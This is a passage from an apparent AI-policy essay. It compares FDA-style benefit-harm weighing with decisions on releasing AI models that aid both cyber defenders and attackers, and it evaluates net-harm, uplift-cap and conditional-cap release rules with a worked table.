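The FDA also considers the whole group of people who would take a drug. If serious harm would outweigh the benefit across that group, it may refuse the drug even though some patients would gladly accept it. If it can identify patients who are likely to benefit more or be harmed less, it can approve the drug for them alone. Giving a model only to vetted defenders follows the same reasoning.

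Most patients choose to take a drug and bear most of its risk themselves, while ransomware victims never agreed to the release of the model that helped their attacker. Opioid painkillers are a closer comparison. When the FDA reviews them, it counts the risks of misuse, addiction and overdose for other people as well as for patients. Regulators can therefore weigh benefits to one group against harm to another, but they have to count the harm to both groups.

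The agency accepts more uncertainty for a serious disease with few treatments than for a mild one with many. By the same reasoning, assessors could accept weaker evidence for a model that protects hospitals with no good alternative than for one that slightly improves a bank's existing tools. The agency can also require further studies after approval. Such studies matter even more for AI because attackers change their methods in response to defences.

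### Can benefits offset catastrophic harm?

Even with perfect estimates, people would disagree about how to weigh them. On one view, only net harm matters. A firm ruined because a developer withheld a defensive tool is as badly off as a firm ruined by an attacker using that tool. A rule that counts only the second firm could leave more firms ruined overall. Societies also accept a small risk of death for ordinary benefits when they allow driving, so a ban on all such trade-offs would be hard to follow.

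Others argue that many small benefits shouldn't offset a catastrophic or irreversible harm. Suppose a model would prevent a million thefts of £100 each, but would also add a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is ten. If a government values preventing a death at £2 million, the expected cost is £20 million and the benefit is £100 million, so releasing the model reduces expected net harm. But the deaths would be irreversible, unlike the thefts, which banks can refund.

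The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of the attack were 1 in 10,000, the expected cost would be £200 million, and the release would increase net harm. No trial of practical size could distinguish between these two probabilities. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts struggle to judge the likelihood and size of extreme events, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Because the estimates are least reliable where mistakes would do the most harm, even someone who cares only about net harm has a good reason to limit catastrophic risks separately.

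A separate objection is that the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. Suppose a release saves large companies £100 million and costs small firms £60 million. Net harm falls by £40 million, but the small firms have lost money to protect others, without agreeing to it. This objection is weaker if the large companies or the developer pay for small firms' defences. It is also weaker if every firm faces much the same risk and gets much the same protection, because each can then expect to gain, even though some will still lose.

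Weighing benefits against harms seems reasonable for ordinary ransomware and fraud, where victims can often recover and compensation is possible, as long as the assessors report who gains and who loses. It is much harder to justify for pandemics or attacks that could kill thousands of people.

### Three decision rules

These views lead to different rules for releasing a model. A net-harm rule allows the release if expected harm falls. A cap on offensive uplift allows it if attackers' total gain, *a* × *u*, stays below a limit, whatever the benefit to defenders. A cap with defensive conditions also requires certain protections to be in place before release.

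Suppose the cap is 2, so that successful attacks could at most double if defenders did nothing new. Suppose also that the defensive condition is that 75% of small firms have the defence. The table applies the three rules to the starting example and three variations on it.

| Case | *a* × *u* | *c* | *d* | Change in harm | Net-harm rule | Cap | Cap with condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
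| Starting example | 1.8 | 30% | 60% | +48% | Withhold | Release | Withhold |
| Same model, wide adoption | 1.8 | 80% | 60% | −6% | Release | Release | Release |
| Stronger model and defence | 3.0 | 80% | 90% | −16% | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| Weaker model | 1.1 | 30% | 60% | −10% | Release | Release | Withhold |

The cap is the easiest rule to apply because it needs only tests of offence. But in the starting example it allows a release that raises harm by 48%. A cap of 1.5 would block that release, but it would also block the same model when wide adoption made it beneficial.

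A cap also needs a number. Stelling and colleagues criticise a framework for setting its threshold at "material uplift", which it describes as measurable in trials, without specifying how much uplift is material. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to add a safety margin to their thresholds, partly because tests may not draw out a model's full ability.

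If the estimates are right, the net-harm rule never blocks a release that would reduce expected harm. But with the stronger model, a small error changes the decision. If the defence stops 80% of attacks instead of 90%, harm rises by 8% instead of falling by 16%. To make the rule more cautious, assessors could require harm to fall in, say, nine out of ten simulations.

The fixed condition in the third rule protects small firms in the starting example, but it also blocks the weaker model, which would have reduced harm. Assessors can avoid this by using the break-even formula to set the share of firms that must have the defence. That share would be 15% for the weaker model and 74% for the model in the starting example.

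With that change, the third rule becomes a net-harm rule with a ceiling on offensive uplift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a similar approach from traditional safety management, which separates risks into those that nothing can justify, those that companies should reduce as far as reasonably practicable, and those low enough to accept. The revised rule looks like the most defensible one because it counts defensive benefits for ordinary harms but doesn't rely on them when the possible harm is so large that a mistaken estimate would be disastrous.

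The rule would be easier to enforce for models that run on a developer's own servers. The developer could give defenders access first, open the model to others once enough firms were protected, and restrict it again if attacks rose more than expected. A developer that releases an open-weight model can't take it back, so it would have to meet the conditions before release and allow a wider margin for error.
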